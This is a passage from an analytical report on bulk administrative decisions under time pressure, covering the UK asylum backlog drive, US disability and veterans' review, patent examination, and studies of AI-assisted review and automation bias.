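Two more federal appeals courts reached the same result as *Hicks* for somewhat different reasons. In *Jaxson* (June 2020), a unanimous Seventh Circuit panel relied on ordinary administrative law rather than the Constitution. In *Kirk v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held, two to one, that the agency had acted arbitrarily by letting some claimants contest fraud allegations but not others. The court noted that the agency could have fixed this inequality by letting no one contest them, so it also held that due process required a chance to respond. It added that the agency had never alleged that the two claimants knew about the fraud.

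Judge Marvin Quattlebaum dissented in *Kirk*. According to People For the American Way, an advocacy group hostile to his opinion, like Rogers, he argued that claimants had no protected interest in avoiding a review and could apply again. He also maintained that the agency had excluded only the capacity forms. The majority responded by citing letters in which the agency told claimants that it could not consider any evidence from the four doctors.

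The rulings entitled the claimants to a new decision, which they could still lose. In *Casebolt v. SSA* (2019), the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky reversed the terminations in a group of cases and ordered the agency to restore the benefits until it had decided again. If the 55 per cent success rate held for all 1,787 clients, about 800 lost their benefits, and it is unclear how many eventually got them back.

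The Social Security Administration (2020) announced that it would apply *Hicks* even though the decision conflicted with its reading of the statute. Under *Acquiescence Ruling 19-1 (6)*, the agency must now give the claimant the factual basis for its suspicion and let her rebut it before disregarding her evidence. It was still updating its instructions for these cases in November 2024, nine years after the first letters (Social Security Administration, 2024).

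The agency has since changed its practice in other fraud cases too. The inspector general had also referred claimants whose psychiatric reports, from a Dr Kosman, appeared to follow a template. The Social Security Administration (2023) instructed its judges in those cases to consider each person's objection before disregarding the evidence. A judge can do that without calling an investigator to testify every time, the burden the agency had warned of in *Hicks*.

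## Clearing the British asylum backlog

In 2023 the Home Office openly favoured asylum seekers from five countries. This is a better guide to what happens when an honest agency favours a whole group than the approvals of the judge in Huntington, who took bribes. To meet a deadline for clearing the backlog, the Home Office granted protection to more than 13,000 people from these countries, often without the long interview that normally comes before a decision. It also closed thousands of other claims by treating them as withdrawn.

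### The promise

According to the National Audit Office, about 173,000 people were waiting for a first decision on an asylum claim at the end of March 2023, and the Home Office was housing around 109,000 of them. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Neal, 2024), by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, put the cost of hotels for asylum seekers at over £6 million a day.

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, promised in December 2022 to clear the backlog of first decisions by the end of 2023. His Home Secretary explained the next month that this meant only "legacy" claims, those made before 28 June 2022, when a new asylum law took effect. There were 92,601 of them. The Home Office planned to double its decision-makers to 2,500 and triple each one's output.

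The department counts output in stages, each a completed interview or a decision. Decision-makers averaged four stages a month in December 2022 and ten by October 2023. *The asylum backlog*, an analysis by the think tank IPPR, averages over longer periods and reports a smaller rise, from about five to about seven. Even at ten stages a month, an official had about two working days for each, far more time than Cigna's doctors or ICE's division chief had.

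The Home Office was still deciding cases too slowly to meet the deadline. The National Audit Office calculated in June 2023 that it needed to make 2,200 decisions a week. Press reports differ on the audit office's figure for April, with 1,130 in KentOnline and 1,310 in Byline Times' *Rishi Sunak Will Fail Key Pledges on Migrants, National Audit Office Reveals* (2023), but both are far below 2,200.

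### Five nationalities and a questionnaire

The streamlined asylum process began in February 2023 with adults from Afghanistan, Eritrea, Libya, Syria and Yemen. The Home Office chose these nationalities because over 95 per cent of their claims had succeeded in the year to September 2022, and each had received more than 100 grants. The Conversation's *The Home Office is sabotaging its own plan* explains that the rates were so high because four of the countries had armed conflicts and Eritrea conscripts all adults into prolonged military service. Eritrea also imprisons people who leave without an exit visa, which they cannot in practice obtain.

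The Home Office's *Streamlined asylum processing* (2024), the guidance for its staff, sets out these steps:

1. Officials check the claimant's biometrics against security databases and hold a short screening interview about identity, travel and any criminal or security concerns.
2. If the file does not already support a grant, the Home Office sends a questionnaire about nationality, reasons for fearing return, and any activities that might disqualify the claimant.
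3. An official reads the answers alongside the department's notes on the country. The official can grant protection on the papers if the claimant's nationality and risk are established and nothing suggests a security threat, a crime or another matter to investigate.
4. If a few points remain unclear, an official holds a shorter interview, typically 30 to 45 minutes on nationality or 60 to 90 minutes on other facts.
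5. Officials may refuse a claim only after a full interview.

On paper, an official has to consider each file and can send it down another route, so this is not batch clearance. It is closer to a group decision about conditions in a country, followed by an individual check that the claimant comes from there and that nothing disqualifies her. But the guidance also lets the official rely partly on a nationality's high grant rate when deciding whether a claimant has proved her case, so the success of other Syrians counts as evidence about a particular Syrian's claim.

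Neal found that staff borrowed from other departments handled the straightforward grants, which left trained asylum decision-makers free for harder claims. By 27 October 2023, the Home Office had granted asylum or humanitarian protection (a similar status for people who face serious harm) to 13,211 of the 15,650 legacy claimants eligible for the process and refused 128. It extended the process to newer claims in July 2023, and later added Sudanese people who had claimed between 28 June 2022 and 7 March 2023. Children had a separate version, with a short meeting instead of a questionnaire.

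### What an interview would have added

Suppose 1,000 people apply from a country where 95 per cent of claims succeed. If officials interview everyone, they hold 1,000 interviews to identify the 50 people who do not qualify. If they interview only the 100 whose papers raise doubts, they might identify 30 of the 50. They would then wrongly grant 20 claims but avoid 900 interviews, or 45 for each wrong grant. Counting each interview as one stage, a decision-maker who completes four stages a month would need almost 19 years to hold those 900 interviews, and everyone else in the queue would have to wait while officials held them.

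At the December 2022 rate, the Home Office's 1,277 decision-makers could complete about 5,100 stages of asylum claims, such as interviews, each month. Interviewing all 15,650 eligible claimants would have taken them about three months if they did nothing else. This is an upper limit, because the Home Office had already interviewed some of the claimants.

Of the legacy claims that officials granted or refused under the streamlined process, 99 per cent succeeded. This is above the threshold, but it makes the process look slightly better than it was, because grants are quicker than refusals and 1,191 claims were still undecided.

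The ordinary interview was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In August 2022, before the drive began, an internal review of 42 interviews with Afghans found only 18 satisfactory. In 22, the interviewer had not properly investigated the important facts. Interviews of that quality would not have caught all 50 unqualified applicants in the example.

A more serious objection is that the 95 per cent grant rate came from a system in which claimants expected an interview. Once people know that Syrians can avoid one, more applicants may falsely claim to be Syrian, and the old rate would then no longer describe the group. A permanent scheme would lack the cut-off dates that limited this danger in 2023. Even the last legacy claimants had applied nearly eight months before the Home Office announced the process, and the extension covered only claims made before 7 March 2023, about two weeks after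 the announcement.

### What the shorter file leaves out

Refugee law excludes people who have committed certain acts, such as war crimes. Security databases contain only what some authority has already recorded, and a man who served in a brutal militia has good reason to leave it off a questionnaire. An interviewer can ask where he was in a particular year and press him on gaps in his account. The guidance requires officials to take suspected cases out of the streamlined process, but the questionnaire and database checks may not give them grounds for suspicion.

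Some evidence suggests that the sorting worked. By November 2023, officials had moved 169 claimants out of the process, most often because their nationality was disputed or their grounds for protection still had to be established. ICE's staff, by comparison, could not identify a student they had spared because of a dismissed charge. But the 169 were only about 1 per cent of the group, and the Home Office could not tell Neal's inspectors how many short interviews it had held. The inspectors also found no sign of formal monitoring. Without a check on a random sample of the grants, no one can say how many were wrong.

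Deciding a claim by nationality may also harm the claimant later. If the Home Office recognises her as a refugee because she is Eritrean, her file may contain little about what happened to her personally. Her permission to stay lasts five years, after which she can apply to settle. If conditions in her country have improved by then, she may need a personal reason for protection that nobody recorded. She would be better placed than Conn's clients because she could still tell her own story, but memories and documents deteriorate.

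A favourable decision can also cause immediate problems. Newly recognised refugees have 28 days to leave asylum housing, and in 2023 the Home Office started counting from the decision letter instead of from the arrival of the residence permit. Because it had posted the questionnaires in bulk, the grants arrived together, and its staff fell behind in producing permits. At the start of September they had about 3,000 unanswered emails about missing permits. Some refugees received notices to leave before they knew they had been granted asylum. The Big Issue magazine, which Neal cites, collected figures from 52 local authorities that had assessed almost 1,500 refugees as homeless between August and October. The National Audit Office had warned in June that the Home Office risked moving backlogs to local authorities and other parts of the system.

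### Prima facie recognition

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has long accepted group evidence in asylum decisions. Its *Guidelines on International Protection No. 11* define prima facie recognition as granting refugee status on the basis of "readily apparent, objective circumstances" in the country of origin. Governments and UNHCR use it mostly when large groups flee together, but they may also use it within individual procedures. They can use group evidence to support recognition, but they must assess a claim individually before rejecting it.

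The Home Office's rule against refusing anyone without a full interview follows the pattern of prima facie recognition, though the Home Office did not describe its process that way. There is a logical reason to treat grants and refusals differently. If all Eritreans who left illegally face prison, officials who know that an Eritrean woman left illegally can conclude that she does too. But they cannot conclude that a country is safe for a particular woman whose traffickers are looking for her just because it is safe for most people. The ban on collective expulsion in European law reflects a similar concern.

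The Home Office dealt with a group of the second kind in the same year. Sunak had told Parliament that it could declare the vast majority of Albanian claims clearly unfounded. From February to May 2023, all but two of the department's decision-making units worked on them. The outcomes Neal reported were almost the reverse of those in the streamlined process:

| | Legacy claims in the streamlined process, to 27 October 2023 | Albanian claims, 9 January to 12 November 2023 |
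|---|---|---|
| Granted protection or other leave | 13,217 | 498 |
| Refused | 128 | 4,549 |
| Withdrawn | 809 | 9,863 |
| Other outcomes, including decisions recalled for correction | 305 | 1,045 |
| No decision yet | 1,191 | Not counted |

About one in ten Albanian claims that were not withdrawn succeeded. If the Home Office had refused 1,000 such claims as a group, it would have turned away about 100 people whom its officials would have allowed to stay.

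The Home Office weakened the individual examination of Albanian claims, though it did not refuse them as a group. Until April 2023, a second, specially trained official had to check any refusal that certified a claim as clearly unfounded, because the claimant could not appeal. The government then dropped this requirement. The Home Office certified 3,124 Albanian refusals over the whole period. One decision-maker told the inspectors that officials working only on Albanian cases became "case hardened very quickly" and sounded more disbelieving as they heard similar stories.

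### Claims treated as withdrawn

The streamlined process was meant to favour applicants, yet six times as many lost their claims through withdrawal as through refusal. The Home Office was not allowed to refuse anyone without an interview, but if a person failed to return the questionnaire, it could treat the claim as withdrawn without deciding whether she was a refugee.

The first questionnaire was a complicated paper form, available only in English, with a deadline of 20 working days. The Home Office later put it online and allowed 30 days. Under the later guidance, officials also had to send a reminder, then a final letter allowing another 10 working days, and then check that they had the right address. By August 2023, 89 per cent of recipients had responded.

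The Home Office still made mistakes. It sent questionnaires to people who had already had a full interview, and even to some who had refugee status. Lawyers and charities told the inspectors that other claimants had lost their claims without receiving the form. One Libyan did not receive it even though he lived in accommodation the Home Office provided, and he found out he had lost his claim when he heard that his support was ending.

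At the group's usual success rate of 95 per cent, about 770 of the 809 withdrawn claims would have succeeded. The real number is probably lower, because some claimants had probably left the country or had reasons for not replying. But a missing form is weak evidence against a claim that would almost certainly have succeeded on its merits. The Home Office could reinstate a claim only if the person came forward again.

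Withdrawals were far more common outside the streamlined process. Between June 2022 and October 2023, they made up 22 per cent of all asylum outcomes. An internal review in February 2023 examined 49 "implicit" withdrawals, in which the Home Office had decided that the claimant was not cooperating or had disappeared, and found 28 unsatisfactory. In four cases, staff had produced the interview invitation on the same day as the letter about failing to attend. Some staff said they did this when they had no address for the claimant, which may be a reason to close a file but does not show that the claimant ignored an invitation.

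The Home Office did not check more withdrawals after the review. It put only one through quality assurance between November 2022 and October 2023. One manager told the inspectors, "If we took a beat, some of these cases would not be withdrawals." Over 8,000 more claims were withdrawn in the last quarter of 2023, three quarters of them implicitly, according to IPPR's *Quick decisions on asylum ‘could come back to haunt’ the Home Office* (2024).

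The way the government counted progress encouraged withdrawals, because a withdrawal removed a claim from the backlog just as a grant or refusal did, and took much less work.

### Refusals, appeals and the end of the year

On 30 November 2023, 18,366 legacy claims were still open. Four weeks later, 4,537 remained, so the Home Office had closed about 3,500 a week, well above the rate it had needed all year. IPPR counted over 15,000 refusals in the final quarter, three times as many as in the previous quarter.

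By then the Home Office was checking fewer of its decisions. It was supposed to review a random 3.5 per cent but missed this target every month from November 2022 to September 2023, partly because managers wanted the specialists to help new recruits instead. In the year to October 2023, 60 per cent of the decisions it checked received one of the top two quality grades, against a target of 75 per cent. Since March, officials had also faced a two-hour limit on straightforward interviews. Lawyers reported refusals with factual mistakes and passages copied from other people's decisions.

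Inspectors returned in 2025 and found that quality had not recovered. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the main decision-making units had missed their quality targets for over two years and that managers had treated quality as less important than output. It also notes that the appeals backlog had grown as the number of first decisions rose. More refusals lead to more appeals even if every refusal is sound, and Tuckett did not examine whether poor decisions were being overturned on appeal more often.

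Bancroft's *Thousands of asylum claims unresolved after three years* reports on a National Audit Office analysis of 5,000 people who claimed asylum in January 2023. By September 2025, 56 per cent of them still had no final outcome. The auditors attributed the growing appeals backlog to shortages of judges and legal aid. These claimants applied too late to be part of the legacy backlog, but their cases show that a first decision may leave a claim unresolved.

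On 2 January 2024, Sunak announced that the government had cleared the backlog, but 4,537 claims remained, about 5 per cent of the original total. The Home Office called these "hard cases", such as people whose age was in dispute or who might have criminal convictions. Chote (2024), the head of the official statistics regulator, wrote in reply to an opposition MP that most people would take the announcement to mean that no claims were left. He thought there might be a good argument for excluding the hard cases from the target, but the government had not made it when it set the target. A chart in the BBC's *Rishi Sunak rebuked by stats watchdog over asylum backlog claim* showed another 98,599 undecided claims from people who had applied after the cut-off date.

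### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office has since tested software that shortens the work on each case without skipping the interview. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools piloted between May and December 2024. One uses a large language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in different countries and summarises the results.

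The Home Office compared 334 cases handled with the summary tool to 95 without it, and 270 cases handled with the search tool to 214 without it. Decision-makers logged their own times. Those with the summary tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster than the comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent, and those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without each tool.

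A technical specialist checked each summary before any decision-maker saw it, a safeguard that would be expensive to keep. The specialists removed 9 per cent of the summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete, so the time savings and the reassuring quality results come from the other 91 per cent. Without this check, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries reaching decision-makers would be faulty, and the faults would be hard to spot because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from.

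Keeping the specialists could cancel out the savings. The percentages imply that the comparison group spent about 72 minutes on a transcript. A specialist who checks a summary properly against the transcript may well need more than the 23 minutes that the summary saves the decision-maker. The evaluation gives no figure for the specialists' time. On the search tool's accuracy, it reports only that 79 per cent of users were confident in the answers.

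The Home Office maintains that neither tool can replace any part of the decision. The people it interviewed did not think the summaries had influenced them, which is somewhat reassuring, but people are not good judges of what has influenced them. If officials start to rely on the summary and skim the transcript, they will be considering a second-hand account of the evidence, as the Australian minister did in *Tickner*.

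In November 2025, the minister Norris told Parliament in a written answer that all asylum decision-makers had the search tool and that the Home Office planned to introduce the summaries fully in the new year (*Asylum*, 2025). In March 2026, Norris still described both tools as piloted (*Asylum*, 2026).

Campaigners have questioned whether the tools are lawful. In March 2026, EIN, an immigration law website, reported on a legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. According to the opinion, both tools write new text for the official to consider, rather than just indexing the evidence, and applicants might be able to challenge decisions on this ground. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that summaries are more likely to misrepresent people whose first language is not English. SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* reports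 that the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses the tools, so they cannot correct a faulty summary before the decision.

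## What less time and more cases do to reviewers

The Home Office planned to double the number of its asylum decision-makers to meet its deadline. An agency that cannot hire has to fit its cases into the hours its staff already work. Suppose ten reviewers each spend six hours a day reading files. Together they have 3,600 minutes a day, so at 30 minutes a case they can examine 120 cases. If a new system sends them 2,400 cases a day, they have 90 seconds for each. Giving every case 30 minutes would take 200 reviewers.

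With only ten, the agency has four options:

- It can let a queue form. The reviewers examine 120 cases a day and leave 2,280. After 20 working days, 45,600 cases are waiting, and clearing that queue alone would take another 380 working days.
- It can spend less time on each case. Ninety seconds may be enough to check a date, but not to read a long file.
- It can read a sample of 120, or one case in 20. If it then approves the rest, it batch-clears 2,280 cases a day.
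- It can send the reviewers fewer cases by making the system flag fewer records. If nothing happens to people without a flag, the agency only misses some of the cases it was looking for. If the system decides the remaining cases itself, nobody examines them.

The number of cases sent to reviewers can depend on technical settings that have little to do with accuracy. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 parliamentary questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She compared eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. Each set-up matched the human coders' labels between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent of the time. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, under which a person would review any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of the answers,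 depending on the set-up. In a system that handles 2,400 cases a day, that would mean between about 22 and 984 referrals. At 30 minutes a case, reading them would take between 11 and 492 hours, while the ten reviewers have 60 hours between them.

Nobody reviewed the flagged answers, and part of the spread may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, since in some set-ups the score could come from a point before the model's final answer. Her other results show a risk for agencies that hope to send people only the doubtful cases. All eight set-ups agreed on about 900 questions, but on 191 of these, roughly one in five, their shared answer differed from the human coders'. A rule that referred only disagreements would not have sent any of those 191 to a person.

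### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The most direct evidence on the effect of less time comes from the U.S. Patent Office, where examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. An application counts as valid until the examiner gives reasons to reject it, so an examiner who has no time to write a rejection has to grant the patent.

The office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application and cuts them by 10 to 15 per cent with each promotion. In one of the simplest fields, compound tools, an examiner has 19.7 hours at pay grade 7 and 10.2 hours at grade 14. In one of the most complex, artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 to 23.4 hours.

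Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these promotions to measure the effect of time. They matched 1.4 million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012 with the career records of about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner with herself at different grades, rather than senior examiners with junior ones, because people who stay and win promotion may have been more generous from the start. Supervisors assign applications largely at random within each technical group, so a promoted examiner should not have received better inventions.

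Examiners granted more patents after every promotion. By grade 14, an examiner's grant rate was 19 percentage points higher than at grade 7, in an office that granted 68 per cent of applications overall. The increase was 11 to 14 points in versions of the analysis that controlled for experience or type of application, and 9 points in one that followed only examiners who rose from grade 7 to grade 14. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner must combine several earlier documents. The owners of the resulting patents were generally less likely to renew them, and later patents cited them less often.

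Promotion to the top grades also gives examiners the right to sign off on their own work, which might make them more lenient. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which brought fewer hours per case and no new signing powers. Examiners also don't seem to have simply grown lax with age, since their grant rates jumped after they reached grade 14 and then drifted down over the following years.

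Nobody established which applications deserved patents, so Frakes and Wasserman infer that many of the additional patents were invalid by assuming that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. The study also covers much slower work than batch clearance. Even the most hurried examiner in the simplest field had ten hours per application, so the result does not show what happens when an official's time per case falls from ten minutes to the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent.

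The direction of the effect probably carries over, though. With less time, more cases ended in the outcome that took the least work. That outcome was a grant at the Patent Office, a refusal in Cigna's system, and often a withdrawal in the asylum backlog.

### A second check on veterans' appeals

An agency with hurried reviewers might have someone else check a sample of their decisions for mistakes. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputed benefit claims by U.S. veterans, did this for years. It had about 90 judges, who each had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article for Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, by two of the researchers who studied the board. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 80 to 96 minutes for a case that typically includes thousands of pages of exhibits. Judge Daugherty in Huntington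 had about the same amount of time per case.

The board randomly selected 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions for "quality review" by staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they sent the judge a memorandum so that he could correct the draft before it went out. Because the selection was random, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) could compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions as in an experiment in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Quality review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court overturned the result.

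The attorneys seem to have applied a much more lenient standard than the court. They found defective reasoning one sixth as often in the same decisions. When the attorneys had called a decision free of error and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back about three quarters of the time. That figure overstates the error rate among all decisions, because veterans are more likely to appeal the bad ones. The difference in how often they found defective reasoning is less open to this objection, because the attorneys and the court reviewed the same decisions.

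The board also had a motive for leniency. It calculated an "accuracy rate" from the attorneys' findings and reported it to Congress, so every error they recorded made the board look worse. David Ames, one of the researchers and a former head of the quality review office, said in Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) that the board was wasting talented attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number". The board raised its output by 62 per cent between 2017 and 2018 and still reported an accuracy of 94 per cent. One judge said, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed," and that he now signed decisions he would once have refused to sign.

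Judges in both groups were equally hurried, so this experiment tested the second check and not the judges' workload. It shows that an agency can run a random audit for over a decade, publish a reassuring result and learn little about its errors. It does not show that second checks are useless in general, since a team with no stake in the score might have found more. The board was still checking random drafts each month when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined it for *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). GAO found that the board had not fully assessed the causes of its most common errors.

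### Default judgments with and without an AI assistant

A default judgment is a ruling made for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6 per cent of defendants respond. Court staff are therefore often the only people who might notice that a debt is too old to collect, or that the company suing has not shown that it owns the debt. Like staff at a benefits agency, they check long files against fixed legal requirements.

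The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that a research attorney spends four minutes on each. The files they sampled averaged about 55 pages, which works out to between four and five seconds a page.

The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Research assistants spent an average of 14 minutes on each case. They found that 4 per cent had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, and that the court should have reduced the amount in 10 per cent and required corrections in 32 per cent. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds used in the audit, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

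The team then built a "Default Assistant" with a large language model. For each legal requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the passages in the file that support the recommendation. To test it, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student received 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. When time ran out, the website saved the student's answers and marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. The analysis compares 204 case reviews from each group, a total of 408, although 66 students with 12 cases each would produce 792.

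On the average requirement, students with the assistant were correct 5.3 percentage points more often and took 12.8 seconds (26 per cent) less. The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a fact. For instance, accuracy on the date of the debtor's last payment rose from 78 to 88 per cent. Overall accuracy in comparing the sum requested with the original complaint barely changed, but students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 defects of that kind, compared with 11 for students without it.

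The automatic "satisfied" complicates these results. Most requirements in most cases really were satisfied, so a blank answer usually counted as a correct one. The reported figures make it possible to work out how a student would have scored who opened nothing and let the clock run out every time:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Every answer left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 88% | 94% | 94% |
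| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 | 0 |
| Valid items wrongly rejected | About 140 | About 75 | 0 |

On the study's main measure, a student who read nothing would have scored as well as the group with the assistant and better than the group without it. The number of defects caught does distinguish that student from both groups. It also shows that the assistant improved accuracy mostly by preventing unfounded objections, and less by exposing bad cases.

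Worledge and colleagues do not report how often the automatic answer applied. It may have been rare, since the timing results imply that students spent a little under six minutes on the seven requirements without the assistant and a little over four with it, well below the limit. These are averages, though, so some reviews could still have run out of time. If the unaided students ran out of time more often, the automatic answer would have raised their accuracy and lowered the number of defects they caught. The study would then understate the assistant's benefit for accuracy and overstate its benefit for catching defects.

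In a real office, the same default would do more damage, because the file would record a requirement as satisfied when nobody had checked it, and a supervisor could not tell that entry from a genuine check. If the default were "not reviewed", the office could at least count the requirements nobody had checked.

There are reasons for caution about the rest of the study. The students were new to the work, but they had more than twice as much time as the court's staff and a checklist that the court does not use as standard. They used the assistant in a single session, and someone who relies on it for months may check it less. The people who built the tool also ran the test. They plan a year-long study at the court itself.

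### When reviewers follow wrong advice

The students sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation from the assistant on points that unaided students got right. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. But the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad.

Child protection workers in an American county did better still. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills 2025, revised February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 observations and about 170 workers. Teams of about five met each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and had only minutes for each. For a random set of families, they could also consult an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the risk that the child would end up in foster care. They consulted it in at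 least 73 per cent of those decisions.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children in the group with the score than in the control group, even though the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. The workers did not just investigate the families with the highest scores. Their meeting notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they did not test this directly, because no group of families had their cases decided by the algorithm alone.

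The trial shows that a recommendation can improve hurried decisions, but its conditions were very different from those of clearing a list. The workers discussed each family together, knew things from the hotline call that the algorithm didn't, and could ignore the score. The trial also didn't change how many families they had to consider.

Earlier experiments in the public sector found no automation bias either. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, last revised in June 2022, reports three of them, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This does not mean that they checked either one properly, because an official who signs whatever her colleague recommends would also show no automation bias on this measure. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more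 readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being decided on, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert, but the civil servants in the third experiment did not.

How often people follow wrong AI advice seems to depend a good deal on who they are. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with members of the public on easy identification tasks in which the AI's advice was wrong. After adjustment for differences such as practice scores, the public followed the wrong advice an estimated 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across thirteen older experiments, nine of which showed automation bias. The other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work, while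 five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

This is encouraging for administrative review, since officials are experts doing their own jobs. But the survey also suggests that the online workers did badly because they try to finish as many tasks as they can, as fast as they can. An official with 90 seconds per case and a daily target has the same incentive to rush. No experiment described here put officials in that position. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites the nearest evidence, a 2022 experiment in which people stuck more closely to an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide.

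Accurate advice matters as well. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on delays in American food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which correct chatbot advice helped caseworkers answer factual questions. The interface for batch clearance is usually a list, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias varies with the interface, the task and how accountable people are for their decisions.

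### How a list differs from a file

None of these studies compared officials who worked from a list with officials who had the files. The effects of a list are therefore mostly inferred from other kinds of work, and some of these inferences are better supported than others.

A list usually carries the same recommendation for everyone on it. In the housing office, all 1,000 rows said "refuse", so the official had no reason to compare strong cases with weak ones. The mistakes on such a list are also likely to be similar, because they come from the same program. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 finding that people who correct a machine's labels leave errors with a more regular pattern than people who label from scratch. They also warn that reviewers may agree with each other only because they all saw the same suggestions. If that holds for officials, a second signature on the list adds little.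 None of the studies above measured this effect in administrative review.

A row on a list often has no reasons of its own either. The law students could click on a quotation and see the page it came from, which let them catch a mistake in seconds. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they could check it against the evidence, and more when the machine explained it in its own words. Their own experiment did not isolate the effect of the quotations, because the students had either the whole assistant or no assistant. Still, an official who sees only "refuse" will probably catch fewer mistakes, because she has nothing to check it against. To find the 30 false flags, she would have to open all 1,000 files, which would take 25 hours at 90 seconds each.

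False flags may also be hard to notice because they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people looking for a particular kind of item missed a larger share when there were fewer to find. In one experiment, when only 10 per cent of the items were of that kind, individuals missed more than half of them. False flags made up 3 per cent of the housing office's list.

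Adding more reviewers reduced the misses in most conditions, but not in that one, for an arithmetical reason. If three reviewers decide by majority and each independently misses a false flag 40 per cent of the time, the majority misses it about 35 per cent of the time. If each misses it 60 per cent of the time, the majority misses it about 65 per cent of the time, so voting makes the result worse. An office could avoid this by opening the file whenever a single reviewer objected, though its staff would have more to read. The experiments involved people labelling data, so it is an inference that officials who review benefits or visas miss rare mistakes at similar rates.

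Finally, rejecting a recommendation usually takes more work than accepting it. The housing official can approve 1,000 refusals with one click, but to spare one tenant she has to open the file, find the mistake and probably write a note. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 American online workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Workers who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more mistakes than those who only had to mark the wrong one. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

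The patent study comes closest to measuring how this effort affects officials, because an examiner has to write out a rejection but not a grant. But all the examiners worked under that rule, so the study measured the effect of time, not effort. An agency could test the effect of effort at little cost by requiring half its officials, chosen at random, to give a reason for each refusal they accept as well as for each one they reject. Outside reviewers could then read a sample of both groups' files.

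## The American ban on systematic voter removals before elections

The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 bans one kind of batch clearance in the United States for the last 90 days before every federal election. In that period, states may not run programmes that systematically remove voters from the rolls, though officials can still remove people one at a time. The ban exists because an election office can put a wrongly removed citizen back on the roll, but after election day it cannot give her the vote she missed. HMRC, by contrast, could backdate the child benefit it had wrongly stopped.

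Under the Act, if a state runs a programme whose purpose is to "systematically remove the names of ineligible voters", it must finish at least 90 days before the election. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Respondent in Support of Petitioner*, filed in August 2026 in a Supreme Court case about the ban, sets out four exceptions. Even in the last 90 days, a state may use a list to remove people who:

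- asked to come off the roll,
- have died,
- lost the vote because of a criminal conviction, or
- lost it because of mental incapacity.

The ban covers removals based on lists of people who seem to have moved. The main dispute is whether it also covers removals based on lists of suspected noncitizens. According to KERA News' *A federal law bans late voter roll purges*, the Act applies in 44 states and Washington, D.C. The "quiet period", as election lawyers call it, began on 5 August for the midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

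### Why the Act sets a date

Congress wanted eligible voters who were removed by mistake to have time to correct the error and still vote. In Arizona, that time can run out quickly. Under a 2022 law, a county official who identifies a registered voter as a noncitizen writes to her and cancels her registration if she does not send documentary proof of citizenship within 35 days.

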